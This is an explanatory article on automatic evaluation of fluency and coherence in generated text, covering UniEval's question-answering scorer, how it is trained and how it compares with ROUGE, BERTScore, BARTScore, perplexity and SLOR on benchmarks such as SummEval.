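# Automatic evaluation of fluency and coherence in generated text: UniEval and other question-answering evaluators

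## What fluency and coherence mean and how text was scored before

Automatic evaluation of generated text means using a computer to score text that a computer has written, such as a summary, a translation or a reply in a conversation. The model or formula that produces the score is called an evaluator. Human ratings are still the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers use evaluators to compare systems. Two of the qualities they most often want to measure are fluency, the quality of individual sentences, and coherence, the way the sentences of a passage fit together into an organised whole. A question-answering evaluator asks a language model a question, such as "Is this a fluent paragraph?", and takes the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. The standard example is UniEval, described in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*,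 which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained to score several qualities, usually called dimensions, separately.

Zhong and colleagues introduce UniEval with a machine-written summary of a news article about the footballer Harry Kane. In its three sentences, Kane is up for two player-of-the-season awards, "has been released from the awards ceremony on Sunday", and "features in a new animation". Each sentence is passable English, but they don't connect. Expert ratings of the summary, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were 1.00 for fluency and 0.00 for coherence, and UniEval's scores were 0.92 and 0.04. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, gave it 0.44. A clumsily worded but coherent summary could get the same score, so a single number doesn't show which quality is lacking. Zhong and colleagues chose this example to present their own evaluator, and one summary is no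 evidence of how often UniEval gets such cases right.

### Definitions from a rating form

The usual definitions of fluency and coherence come from a questionnaire used in the 2005 Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a summarisation contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors scored every summary from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on five qualities of its language. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005* lists these as grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity (whether the reader can tell who "he" is), focus, and structure and coherence. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) borrowed the wording of two of these for a dataset of human ratings that researchers now widely use to test evaluators.

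SummEval defines fluency as "the quality of individual sentences". A summary "should have no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences" that make it hard to read. DUC called this grammaticality. SummEval defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences". A summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information", rather than just be a heap of related information. SummEval's other two dimensions are consistency and relevance. A consistent summary contains only statements the article supports, and a relevant one selects the important content without padding or repetition.

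Fluency and coherence scores differ in opposite directions in two of SummEval's examples, both about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. Experts gave a summary containing the phrase "camera camera camera" 1.7 out of 5 for fluency and 3.3 for coherence. Another summary, with clean sentences but muddled pronouns, got 4.7 for fluency and 2.7 for coherence.

In 2005, summaries could be grammatical but incoherent because most DUC systems copied sentences from 25 to 50 newspaper articles and joined them without rewording. The copied sentences were usually grammatical even when they didn't fit together. On grammaticality, the weakest human writer in Dang's comparison did significantly better than only 8 of the 32 systems. On structure and coherence, every human writer beat 30 of them, and the other two systems both took their text from a single article and kept its order. Neural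 systems narrowed the gap between fluency and coherence but did not close it. In SummEval, one system averaged 4.50 for fluency and 2.38 for coherence, while BART, among the best there, averaged 4.90 and 4.18.

For dialogue, Zhong and colleagues follow earlier work on chatbots and define coherence as whether a reply is a valid continuation of the conversation so far. Even a one-sentence reply can fail that test, whereas SummEval's definition of coherence hardly applies to a single sentence. A good result on dialogue coherence is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can judge how well a paragraph is organised. Fluency is replaced by "naturalness", which is whether a person would plausibly say such a thing.

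Researchers also disagree about what fluency and coherence mean within one kind of text. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) read 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 that reported human ratings of generated text, and used the definitions, instructions and questions in each to work out what had been measured. Ratings reported as "fluency" covered 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, and those reported as "coherence" covered 8. Over half the papers defined none of their criteria. The exact counts are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about which criterion a paper had used (in the last agreement test before the final round, their agreement was between 0.12 and 0.25, where 0 is chance), partly because the papers gave them too little information. Howcroft and colleagues' own definition of fluency, a text that "flows well"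 and is not a string of unconnected parts, is close to what SummEval calls coherence.

Newer work still defines fluency in different ways. *LLM for Comparative Narrative Analysis* (2025) repeats SummEval's definitions nearly word for word. The rating guidelines in *LingGen* (2024) define fluency as grammar plus "logical flow" and cap the score at 3 out of 5 when the grammar is perfect but the logic is not. Under that rule, the Kane summary would probably not have received full marks. According to *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), machine translation researchers have almost never given raters a proper definition of fluency and have relied on the raters' intuition. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) reports that terminology and procedure still vary considerably between studies. When someone reports that an evaluator "measures fluency", it is therefore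 useful to check what definition, if any, the raters were given.

### What the earlier evaluators measured

An evaluator can use up to three texts: the generated text, the source and the reference. The source is the input given to the system, such as the article to be summarised. The reference is a model answer that people have written or checked. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, call an evaluator reference-free if it needs no reference, even if it uses the source. UniEval is reference-free for fluency and coherence, and in summarisation it uses a reference only for relevance.

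References cost money, and each offers only one wording of content that could usually be worded well in many ways. References can also be poor. The experts in SummEval rated the reference summaries of its news dataset at 3.26 for coherence, well below BART's 4.18, because many of them were made by joining bullet points. Similarity to such references is therefore a poor measure of a summary's coherence.

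ROUGE, the best known of the reference-based scores, is a matter of counting. Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed it in 2004, at a time when even a simple manual evaluation for one DUC contest would take over 3,000 hours of work. Its basic form takes all the n-grams (runs of n words) in the reference and computes the share that also turn up in the generated text:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

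ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one of the reference's three word pairs ("the gunman"), so both score 1/3 on ROUGE-2, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores them 3/4 and 2/4. Lin also considers the reference written backwards, "gunman the killed police", which gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1 because it contains all four words.

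That last string is extremely disfluent. Counting shared words also misses incoherence, because the three sentences about Kane share the same number of words with the reference whatever order they are in. These gaps were not an oversight, since ROUGE measures content and Lin tested it against human judgements of content coverage, meaning how much of a model summary's content the generated summary contained.

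Counting matching words treats "kill" and "killed" as a mismatch. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues addressed this in *BERTScore* (2019) by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model (here BERT) uses to represent each token, a word or piece of a word, in context. For each token in the generated text, the metric finds the reference token with the most similar embedding, measured by cosine similarity. Averaging these similarities gives precision. Matching each reference token to the generated text in the same way gives recall, and papers usually quote the harmonic mean of the two, called F1. Paraphrases now earn credit, and because the embeddings depend on context, scrambling a sentence usually changes its score. But the score still measures similarity to one reference, so a low value may come from bad grammar, bad order, missing content or a different but equally good choice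 of what to say.

Weizhe Yuan, Graham Neubig and Pengfei Liu took another route in *BARTScore* (2021). They asked how probable a text is under BART, a model trained to generate text, when BART has some other text as its input. For an input x and a scored text y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the general formula is

BARTScore = Σ ωₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where ωₜ is the weight of token t. With equal weights that add up to 1, this is the average log probability per token. It is never above zero, and less negative is better. The Kane summary, with the reference as input, scored −5.45, which works out at a typical probability of about 0.4% per token. The choice of input and scored text gives four versions: from source to generated text (faithfulness), from reference to generated text (precision), from generated text to reference (recall), and the average of the last two.

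BARTScore needs no reference when it takes the source as input. A garbled phrase should lower the probability of the text, and so should a sentence that has nothing to do with the one before it. An invented fact or an unusual name also lowers it, and all of these effects go into the same sum. When Zhong and colleagues compared BARTScore with UniEval, they followed Yuan, Neubig and Liu in using the source-to-text version to score coherence, consistency and fluency. Because the three scores are the same number, BARTScore cannot give the Kane summary the high fluency score and low coherence score it should get.

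Narrower tools existed, such as perplexity for the fluency of a sentence and entity grids for the coherence of a passage, but each measured only one of these qualities.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers test an evaluator by scoring a set of texts with it and comparing the results with human marks for the same texts. A mark out of 5 and a log probability are on different scales, so the comparison usually considers only whether the evaluator ranks the texts in the same order as people do.

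| Summary | Human mark | Evaluator's score | Human rank | Evaluator's rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 0.81 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 4.5 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.9 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.35 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 2.2 | 0.40 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rho works from the differences in rank. With n items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

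Here Σd² is 4 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's tau instead compares the order of each pair of items. Five items make ten pairs, and the two rankings agree on eight and disagree on two (A with B, and D with E). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both measures are 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

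Tau and rho respond differently to the same mistakes. Suppose the evaluator had ranked the summaries B, C, A, D, E. Again only two pairs are in the wrong order, so tau stays at 0.6. But A has now dropped two places, so the squared rank differences add up to 6 and rho falls to 0.7. Tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data, so comparing one paper's rho with another's tau can easily mislead. Both formulas need correcting for ties, which are common when people mark out of 5.

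Zhong and colleagues computed both for the older evaluators on SummEval, whose summaries come from systems released between 2017 and 2019. These are the values of rho:

| Evaluator | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.115 | 0.326 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.193 | 0.312 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.356 | 0.356 |

ROUGE correlates with human ratings of relevance far better than with ratings of coherence or fluency, as one would expect of a measure of content. BARTScore correlates best on all three, but its figures for coherence and fluency come from comparing the same score with two different sets of human ratings.

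An evaluator's scores can correlate fairly well with human ratings of a quality without measuring that quality. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each summarisation system's scores and ranked the systems rather than individual summaries. ROUGE-1 reached a tau of 0.25 with coherence and 0.52 with fluency. It counts shared words and ignores their order, so it cannot detect bad grammar. The 0.52 probably arose because some systems were better than others at several things at once.

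Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They found that the older scores ROUGE and BLEU, its counterpart in translation, were still used as main indicators of quality, usually alongside newer measures. They also checked 50 papers by hand and found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of an automatic score, depending on the annotator, specified which quality the score was supposed to measure.

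## How a yes/no question becomes a score

UniEval's input begins with a question that names the quality to score, whereas BARTScore's input doesn't specify one. A user can therefore, in principle, have UniEval score another quality just by writing a new question.

### One score, step by step

Zhong and colleagues built UniEval on T5-large, a Google language model that takes one text as input and produces another. Suppose the task is to score the fluency of the last sentence about Kane. The program, which the first author, Zhong (2022), released in a public code repository, joins the question and the sentence into a single string:

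> question: Is this a fluent paragraph? paragraph: The Tottenham striker features in a new animation.

T5 reads the string and computes a probability for every token that could begin its answer. The program looks up two of these, "Yes" and "No", and calculates

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. The remaining 0.25 is spread over other tokens and doesn't affect the score. The model doesn't have to write an answer, because the score is computed directly from the probabilities. Only the ratio of "Yes" to "No" matters, so probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 would also give 0.80. Cases where much of the probability falls on other tokens are probably rare, since after training nearly all of it should fall on the two answer words.

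An earlier use of the same arithmetic suggests that the division matters. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020) describes a version of T5 that sorts search results by answering "true" or "false" to whether a document is relevant to a query. Comparing the two words with each other worked, but ranking documents by the model's raw score for "true", or by the probability of "true" among all possible tokens, gave results close to zero on the usual measures of search quality. This is probably because some inputs raise or lower the raw scores of both words together, and only a comparison cancels this out.

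### What goes into each question

The four summarisation questions come with different texts:

| Dimension | Question | Text supplied with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is this a fluent paragraph? | One sentence of the summary |
| Coherence | Is this a coherent summary to the document? | The whole summary and the source |
| Consistency | Is this claim consistent with the document? | One sentence of the summary and the source |
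| Relevance | Is this summary relevant to the reference? | The whole summary and the reference |

For fluency and consistency, the program scores each sentence separately and takes the average. A two-sentence summary therefore needs six runs of the model: two each for fluency and consistency, and one each for coherence and relevance. A sentence's fluency score cannot depend on the article or on the sentence before it.

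The dialogue version works the same way. To score naturalness, the model is given only the chatbot's reply. For coherence, it is also given the conversation so far. For groundedness, which is whether the reply uses a fact supplied to the chatbot, it is given the reply and the fact. For engagingness, it is given all three, and the program adds up the sentence scores instead of averaging them, on the assumption that two interesting sentences are more engaging than one. In Zhong's dialogue example, a two-sentence reply scores 1.75 for engagingness and about 0.95 to 1.00 for everything else. The high engagingness score raises the "overall" score, a plain average, to 1.12, although the scale appears to run from 0 to 1.

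The wording of a question sometimes differs between the paper and the code. For groundedness, the example question in the paper is whether the reply uses knowledge from the fact, while the question in the code is whether the reply is consistent with it. A reply that ignores the fact could fail the first question and pass the second. Zhong and colleagues don't report how much the scores change with the wording, so copying the questions from the code is the safer way to get comparable scores.

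The program cuts off any input beyond 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Because the source comes last, a long article loses its ending. This probably does little harm with news, where the main points usually come first, but a summary sentence based on the missing part will seem to have no support. The cut does more harm in long conversations, because the history runs from the oldest turn to the newest and so loses the most recent turns, which a coherent reply has to follow.

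The repository also contains a small example that shows the dimensions coming apart. The source is a two-sentence story: Peter and Elizabeth take a taxi to a party in the city, where Elizabeth collapses and someone rushes her to hospital. The summary to be scored is "Peter and Elizabeth attend party city. Elizabeth rushed hospital." These are the scores:

| Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Overall |
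|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.948 | 0.883 | 0.429 | 0.636 | 0.724 |

The summary tells the story in the right order but in clipped, ungrammatical sentences, and UniEval scores it high on coherence and much lower on fluency. The Kane summary has the opposite problem, with clean sentences that don't connect. The overall score is again the plain mean of the four dimensions, and 0.724 doesn't show that the grammar is broken. The score also depends on which dimensions are included. Someone without a reference would have to leave out relevance, and the mean of the other three is 0.754.

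### What the number means

UniEval's training uses no human ratings. The model is trained on equal numbers of intact texts and texts that a program has damaged, and learns to answer "Yes" to the intact ones and "No" to the damaged ones. Its score is best understood as confidence that a text resembles the intact training examples more than the damaged ones. If that confidence were perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.8 would mean that four out of five training texts like the one being scored were intact. That interpretation would hold only where half of all texts are damaged, which is not true of a good summarisation system's output.

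A score of 0.8 does not mean that a text is twice as good as one that scores 0.4. For example, the repository includes scores for two summaries of an article about the footballer Andros Townsend's row with the pundit Paul Merson. Both summaries mention the row and Tottenham's draw with Burnley, as does the reference summary. One also includes a detail from the reference, that Townsend came on in the 83rd minute. UniEval gives that summary 0.50 for relevance and the other 0.02, but few readers would consider it about 24 times as relevant.

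Training of this kind also tends to push scores towards the ends of the scale. In *X-Eval*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used the same formula with Flan-T5-large, a relative of UniEval's model with about 780 million parameters, and compared its scores with human ratings before and after training it as an evaluator. Before training, the scores were spread fairly evenly regardless of the human rating. After training, they agreed better with the human ratings and were mostly close to 0 or 1. Their training differed from UniEval's, and UniEval does produce middling scores, as the telegram example shows. Pushing scores towards the ends doesn't affect rank correlation, but it can change what an average means. If most scores are near the ends, an average of 0.8 over a hundred summaries may mean that eighty passed and twenty failed, rather than that all hundred were fairly good.

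### Learning to answer yes/no questions

The formula does not make a good evaluator on its own. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Flan-T5-large without further training, the scores had a rho of 0.187 with SummEval's coherence ratings and 0.135 with its fluency ratings, hardly better than ROUGE-1's 0.167 and 0.115. Relevance was an exception, at 0.444. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) did better, also without further training, by asking a 3-billion-parameter model about each sentence before asking about the whole text. It reached 0.341 for coherence and 0.285 for fluency. UniEval got 0.575 and 0.449 with a much smaller model, so most of its advantage on these two dimensions must come from its training.

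Zhong and colleagues could not afford enough human ratings for training, so they began with 185,523 examples from existing datasets, all rewritten as yes/no questions. The answer to about half of them is "Yes".

Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, accounts for 85,801 of the training examples. Some of these are about a closely related question, whether two sentences mean the same thing. Another 60,000 are about whether a sentence is the opening of a given news article, with the openings of other articles as wrong candidates. Zhong and colleagues designed this task themselves, hoping it would teach the model how sentences connect and what an article is mainly about. A further 30,128 are general questions, such as whether confectioners' sugar and powdered sugar are the same, each with a passage that contains the answer. The remaining 9,594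 use sentences from CoLA, a collection labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, with the question "Is this a fluent and linguistically acceptable sentence?" Only these last examples, 5% of the total, are directly about grammar.

Training makes two passes over this material. Zhong and colleagues released the resulting model separately, under the name "Boolean Answer Generator", so that others can train their own evaluators from it.

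To find out what each kind of task contributes, they left out one at a time. For this test they used separate evaluators for the four dimensions, each trained only on its own dimension after the yes/no tasks. The figures are rho on SummEval:

| Tasks left out | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.546 | 0.472 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.479 |
| Natural language inference | 0.532 | 0.417 | 0.436 | 0.452 | 0.459 |
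| Opening sentences | 0.498 | 0.462 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| CoLA | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.415 | 0.458 | 0.472 |
| General questions | 0.528 | 0.438 | 0.421 | 0.436 | 0.456 |

As expected, the largest losses on single dimensions come from removing natural language inference, which lowers consistency by 0.055, and removing the opening sentences, which lowers coherence by 0.048. Removing CoLA lowers fluency by only 0.018, but CoLA is by far the smallest of the four sets. Removing the general questions lowers results on all four dimensions and causes the largest average drop, even though these questions have nothing to do with text quality. Zhong and colleagues explain this by arguing that varied questions teach the model to attend to the question. That is plausible, since an evaluator that ignored the question would give every dimension much the same score. The smallest differences in the table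 mean little, because each figure appears to come from a single training run.

### Adding one dimension at a time

The second stage of training trains the model on each dimension with 30,000 examples. Half are intact texts and half are synthetic negatives, which are good texts that a program has damaged by rule. For fluency, the program repeats, deletes or shuffles a run of words. For coherence, it replaces a sentence with one from a similar text.

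According to the paper, the intact texts for summarisation are reference summaries. The script in the repository instead uses the first three sentences of the news article, and the lines that would use the reference summary are disabled. The paper's own examples seem to include both kinds of text. So "intact" may partly mean "like the opening of a news article", which matters when UniEval scores other kinds of text.

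The summarisation evaluator learns its four dimensions one at a time, starting with coherence and moving on to fluency, consistency and relevance. Zhong and colleagues chose this approach because training on all the examples together made the evaluator worse at judging some dimensions, especially coherence, a problem known as negative transfer. The method comes from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Each time the model moves to a new dimension, it trains on the new examples plus a random 20% of the earlier ones, a technique called replay. For example, it first trains on 30,000 coherence examples, then on 30,000 fluency examples plus 6,000 of the coherence examples. The whole training took five hours on two graphics processors.

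These are the results on SummEval, again as rho:

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension after another | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| All dimensions together | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.443 |
| One after another, without the yes/no tasks | 0.477 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.395 | 0.422 |

Skipping the yes/no tasks lowers the average score by 0.052 and reduces the score on every dimension, but the model still beats BARTScore's average of 0.385. Sequential training gains 0.031 over joint training, about two thirds of it in coherence. The four separate evaluators in the earlier table average 0.479, slightly more than the best single model. Using one model therefore saves work but doesn't improve the scores overall. Coherence and fluency rise slightly, while consistency and relevance fall slightly.

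The averages follow the same pattern in dialogue. On Topical-Chat, a set of 360 rated chatbot replies, sequential training averaged 0.577, joint training 0.535, and sequential training without the yes/no tasks 0.513. But here sequential training barely improves on joint training in coherence (0.613 against 0.609) or naturalness (0.514 against 0.512). Most of the gain is in groundedness, which rises from 0.456 to 0.575. If the problem is negative transfer, it affects different dimensions in different tasks.

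Zhong and colleagues credit the improvement to learning simple things first, but their training order does not fit that explanation. They write that their method lets the model start with dimensions that depend on linguistic features, such as fluency, before moving on to those that need a better understanding of the text, and they explain the gain in coherence the same way. Their order for summarisation is coherence, fluency, consistency, relevance, and in dialogue coherence comes before naturalness. By their own description, the sequence starts with one of the harder dimensions, which is also the one that gains most in summarisation.

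The experiment supports training in sequence with replay, but the paper reports no comparison of different orders, so it remains unclear whether the order matters. The result may also have other explanations. Relevance is trained last, and its examples are damaged in much the same way as those for coherence, so the model may in effect be training on coherence again at the end. The amount of training also differed, with the joint model making one to three passes over its data and the sequential model making 0.2 to 2 passes for each dimension.

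The difference between the two versions also affects comparisons in later papers. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.480 on SummEval for their own evaluator and 0.443 for UniEval, but the UniEval figure is for the jointly trained version. Their evaluator leads that version by 0.037, but it leads the sequential version, which Zhong and colleagues recommend, by only 0.006.

### New questions without new training

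Because the quality to be scored is just a phrase in the input, users can substitute a phrase that never occurred in training, which researchers call zero-shot use. Zhong and colleagues tried this with understandability in dialogue, asking "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" On Topical-Chat, the scores had a rho of 0.468 with human ratings, compared with 0.327 for the best result from USR, an earlier evaluator made for dialogue.

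It is debatable how new the understandability question was to UniEval. The model had already learned to answer "Is this a natural response in the dialogue?", which differs by one adjective and is also asked about the reply alone. In the repository's dialogue example, the reply scores 0.950 for naturalness and 0.946 for understandability, so the second score may just be the first under another name. Comparing the naturalness scores with the understandability ratings would settle this, but Zhong and colleagues don't report that comparison. The download page for the dialogue model, *unieval-dialog*, lists understandability with the four trained dimensions and doesn't mention that the model wasn't trained on it.

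Results on other data are much worse. Liu and colleagues tested UniEval on FED, another dataset of rated chatbot conversations, using only qualities that it had not learned. These are its correlations for single replies:

| Quality | Rho |
|---|---|
| Interestingness | 0.435 |
| Specificity | 0.381 |
| Correctness | 0.125 |
| Understandability | 0.082 |
| Semantic appropriateness | 0.051 |

Of these qualities, UniEval does best on interestingness, which is close to engagingness, a quality it was trained on. Understandability falls from 0.468 on Topical-Chat to almost nothing on FED. The FED ratings are at least partly predictable, since GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model from 2023, reached 0.438 on understandability when prompted for a rating.

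For whole conversations, UniEval's correlations with six further qualities, such as depth of topic and likeability, were between −0.070 and 0.085. Liu and colleagues suspect that UniEval had become too specialised in judging single replies. That may explain why it failed on whole conversations, but not why it failed on understandability, which it judged in single replies.

Flan-T5-large, which was not trained as an evaluator, averaged 0.395 on the whole-conversation qualities and scored 0.225 on the understandability of single replies. It is about the same size as UniEval and uses the same formula, but it beat UniEval on these new questions after doing far worse on SummEval's coherence and fluency. UniEval's training on damaged text can't explain the whole difference, because Flan-T5-large had already learned to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks and UniEval's starting model had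 not. Ke and colleagues also started from an instruction-following model, and they report that their evaluator carries over to new dimensions and tasks better than UniEval does.

Zhong and colleagues also tested UniEval on a new kind of text, data-to-text generation, in which a system turns structured information into a sentence, here about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. They used the summarisation evaluator, asking "Is this a fluent utterance?" for naturalness and whether the sentence was informative according to the reference for informativeness. The table gives rho for these tests, including one with the model after the yes/no tasks but before it had learned any of the dimensions.

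| Evaluator | Naturalness, restaurants | Naturalness, hotels | Informativeness, restaurants | Informativeness, hotels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.142 |
| BARTScore | 0.289 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 0.235 | 0.263 |
| UniEval after the yes/no tasks only | 0.348 | 0.310 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.255 |
| UniEval, fully trained for summaries | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.225 | 0.249 | 0.282 |

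The kind of text was new to UniEval, but the fluency question closely resembles one from its summarisation training and another from CoLA. On naturalness, the model trained only on the yes/no tasks did as well as the finished evaluator, with an average correlation of 0.329 against 0.327. The 30,000 examples of good and damaged fluency seem to have added nothing for these short sentences, and the full training helped only with informativeness. UniEval's lead over BARTScore is small, and none of the correlations is high. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same data in 2023, it averaged 0.269, slightly below UniEval.

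## Scoring fluency one sentence at a time

An older way to score fluency is to compute a sentence's probability under a language model. Like BARTScore, this method assumes that garbled wording is improbable, but it needs no source or reference text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Every extra word multiplies the product by a number below 1, so a long sentence gets a lower probability than a short one even if both are flawless. A rare word also lowers the product, even when it is the right word.

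### Perplexity and SLOR

Perplexity corrects for length. For a sentence S of |S| words that has the probability p_M(S) under the model,

perplexity(S) = exp(−ln p_M(S) ÷ |S|)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts each word about as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, also corrects for rare words. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, took it from research on how people judge sentences and applied it to generated text:

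SLOR(S) = (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)) ÷ |S|

Here p_u(S) is the product of the words' overall frequencies in the training text, regardless of context. Higher is better.

Kann and colleagues illustrate the correction with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which are equally fluent. As an invented example, suppose the first five words contribute −12.1 to ln p_M and −25.0 to ln p_u. After "citizen of", the model gives "France" a probability of 1 in 50 and "Tuvalu" 1 in 5,000. In the training text, "France" is one word in 10,000 and "Tuvalu" one in a million.

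| Last word | ln p_M | Perplexity | ln p_u | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −16.0 | 14 | −34.2 | 3.03 |
| Tuvalu | −20.6 | 31 | −38.8 | 3.03 |

Replacing "France" with "Tuvalu" more than doubles the perplexity but leaves SLOR the same, because "Tuvalu" is 100 times rarer both in this context and in general. Real figures rarely cancel out exactly. If six more equally predictable words followed "France", ln p_M would double to −32.0, but the perplexity would stay at 14 because the formula divides by the number of words.

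Kann and colleagues tested these scores on 2,955 texts that four systems had shortened and people had rated for fluency. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how close two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line. SLOR reached 0.454 and perplexity 0.325, while ROUGE-L reached 0.429 using three to five references per text. Correcting for rare words accounts for only about 0.05 of SLOR's lead over perplexity, because the average log probability per word reached 0.403 without that correction. This average ranks sentences in the same order as perplexity, which does worse only because its exponential bends the scale and so lowers Pearson's correlation.

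That benefit also depends on the model. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well with the models tested, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that correcting for length alone works better for BERT and XLNet. But the choice between perplexity and SLOR can matter a great deal when researchers compare systems. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), the large language models Falcon and LLaMA 2 had very high perplexity, which SLOR corrected. Without the large language models, the two measures agreed almost perfectly. Perplexity seems to have penalised these models for less predictable but still fluent wording.

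Text can also have a low perplexity without being fluent. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that strung together common four-word phrases at random, producing text like "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". These strings had a perplexity of 11.6 under GPT-2, a language model from 2019, compared with 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs. In another test, adding 30 copies of a paragraph's last four words reduced perplexity from 21.8 to 8.1. SLOR would probably help with the strings of common words, but not with the repetition, because each new copy is easy to predict even if its words are rare.

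A more basic problem is that a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how likely people are to express a message from whether a sentence expresses it grammatically. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu and colleagues predict that probability is informative about grammar when two sentences carry nearly the same message, but that it poorly separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when their messages are unrelated. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported both predictions.

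Comparisons within such pairs can be very accurate. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) tests whether a model gives the correct sentence in a Romanian pair the higher SLOR. On agreement errors, the model RoBERT did so 97.6% of the time, and people judging a smaller set chose the correct sentence 95.4% of the time. Evaluating fluency is harder because the sentences to be scored don't come with corrected versions for comparison.

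### Splitting and averaging

UniEval instead asks the model a question about fluency. Hu and colleagues warn that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates its knowledge of grammar, because the answer also depends on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means. UniEval addresses this by training the model on many examples of what should count as fluent.

The program Zhong released splits a summary into sentences with NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. It scores each sentence on the question "Is this a fluent paragraph?" and averages the scores. Sentences scoring 0.95, 0.93 and 0.22 give a fluency of 0.70, the same as three sentences scoring 0.70 each. One broken sentence lowers the average less in a longer text. The program returns only the average, so finding the broken sentence requires changing the code or submitting the sentences separately.

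Of the repository's three summaries of the Townsend article, the one containing the sentence "Click here for all the latest arsenal news news" rightly gets the lowest fluency score, 0.60. The other two score 0.92 and 0.93, although they contain lower-case names such as "andros townsend". SummEval's definition of fluency counts capitalisation errors as faults, but they seem to have lowered these scores only slightly.

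The splitter relies on sentence-ending punctuation, so it may treat a bulleted list without full stops as one long sentence, or cut a sentence in two at an unfamiliar abbreviation. Each fragment then counts as a full sentence in the average. These errors are probably a bigger problem with the lists and headings that chatbots produce now than they were with the news summaries of 2022.

### Damaging good text by rule

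The synthetic negatives for fluency come from three rules. The program first draws the length of a span of words from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, which makes about three quarters of the spans three to seven words long. It then repeats, deletes or shuffles a span of that length, with an equal chance of each. Take the sentence "The mayor opened the bridge in front of a crowd on Monday" and the five-word span "in front of a crowd":

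| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat | The mayor opened in front of a crowd the bridge in front of a crowd on Monday. |
| Delete | The mayor opened the bridge on Monday. |
| Shuffle | The mayor opened the bridge crowd of in a front on Monday. |

In the released script, the repeated words can land anywhere in the text, not just next to the original.

The deletion in this example does not harm the sentence, but the training data would still label it as bad. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not estimate how often it occurs. The model cannot detect from such a sentence that words are missing, so the example can only add noise. Other supposedly damaged texts are unchanged, because the program drew a length of zero or the shuffle put the words back in their original order. The probabilities in the script imply that this happens to about 4% of all supposedly damaged texts.

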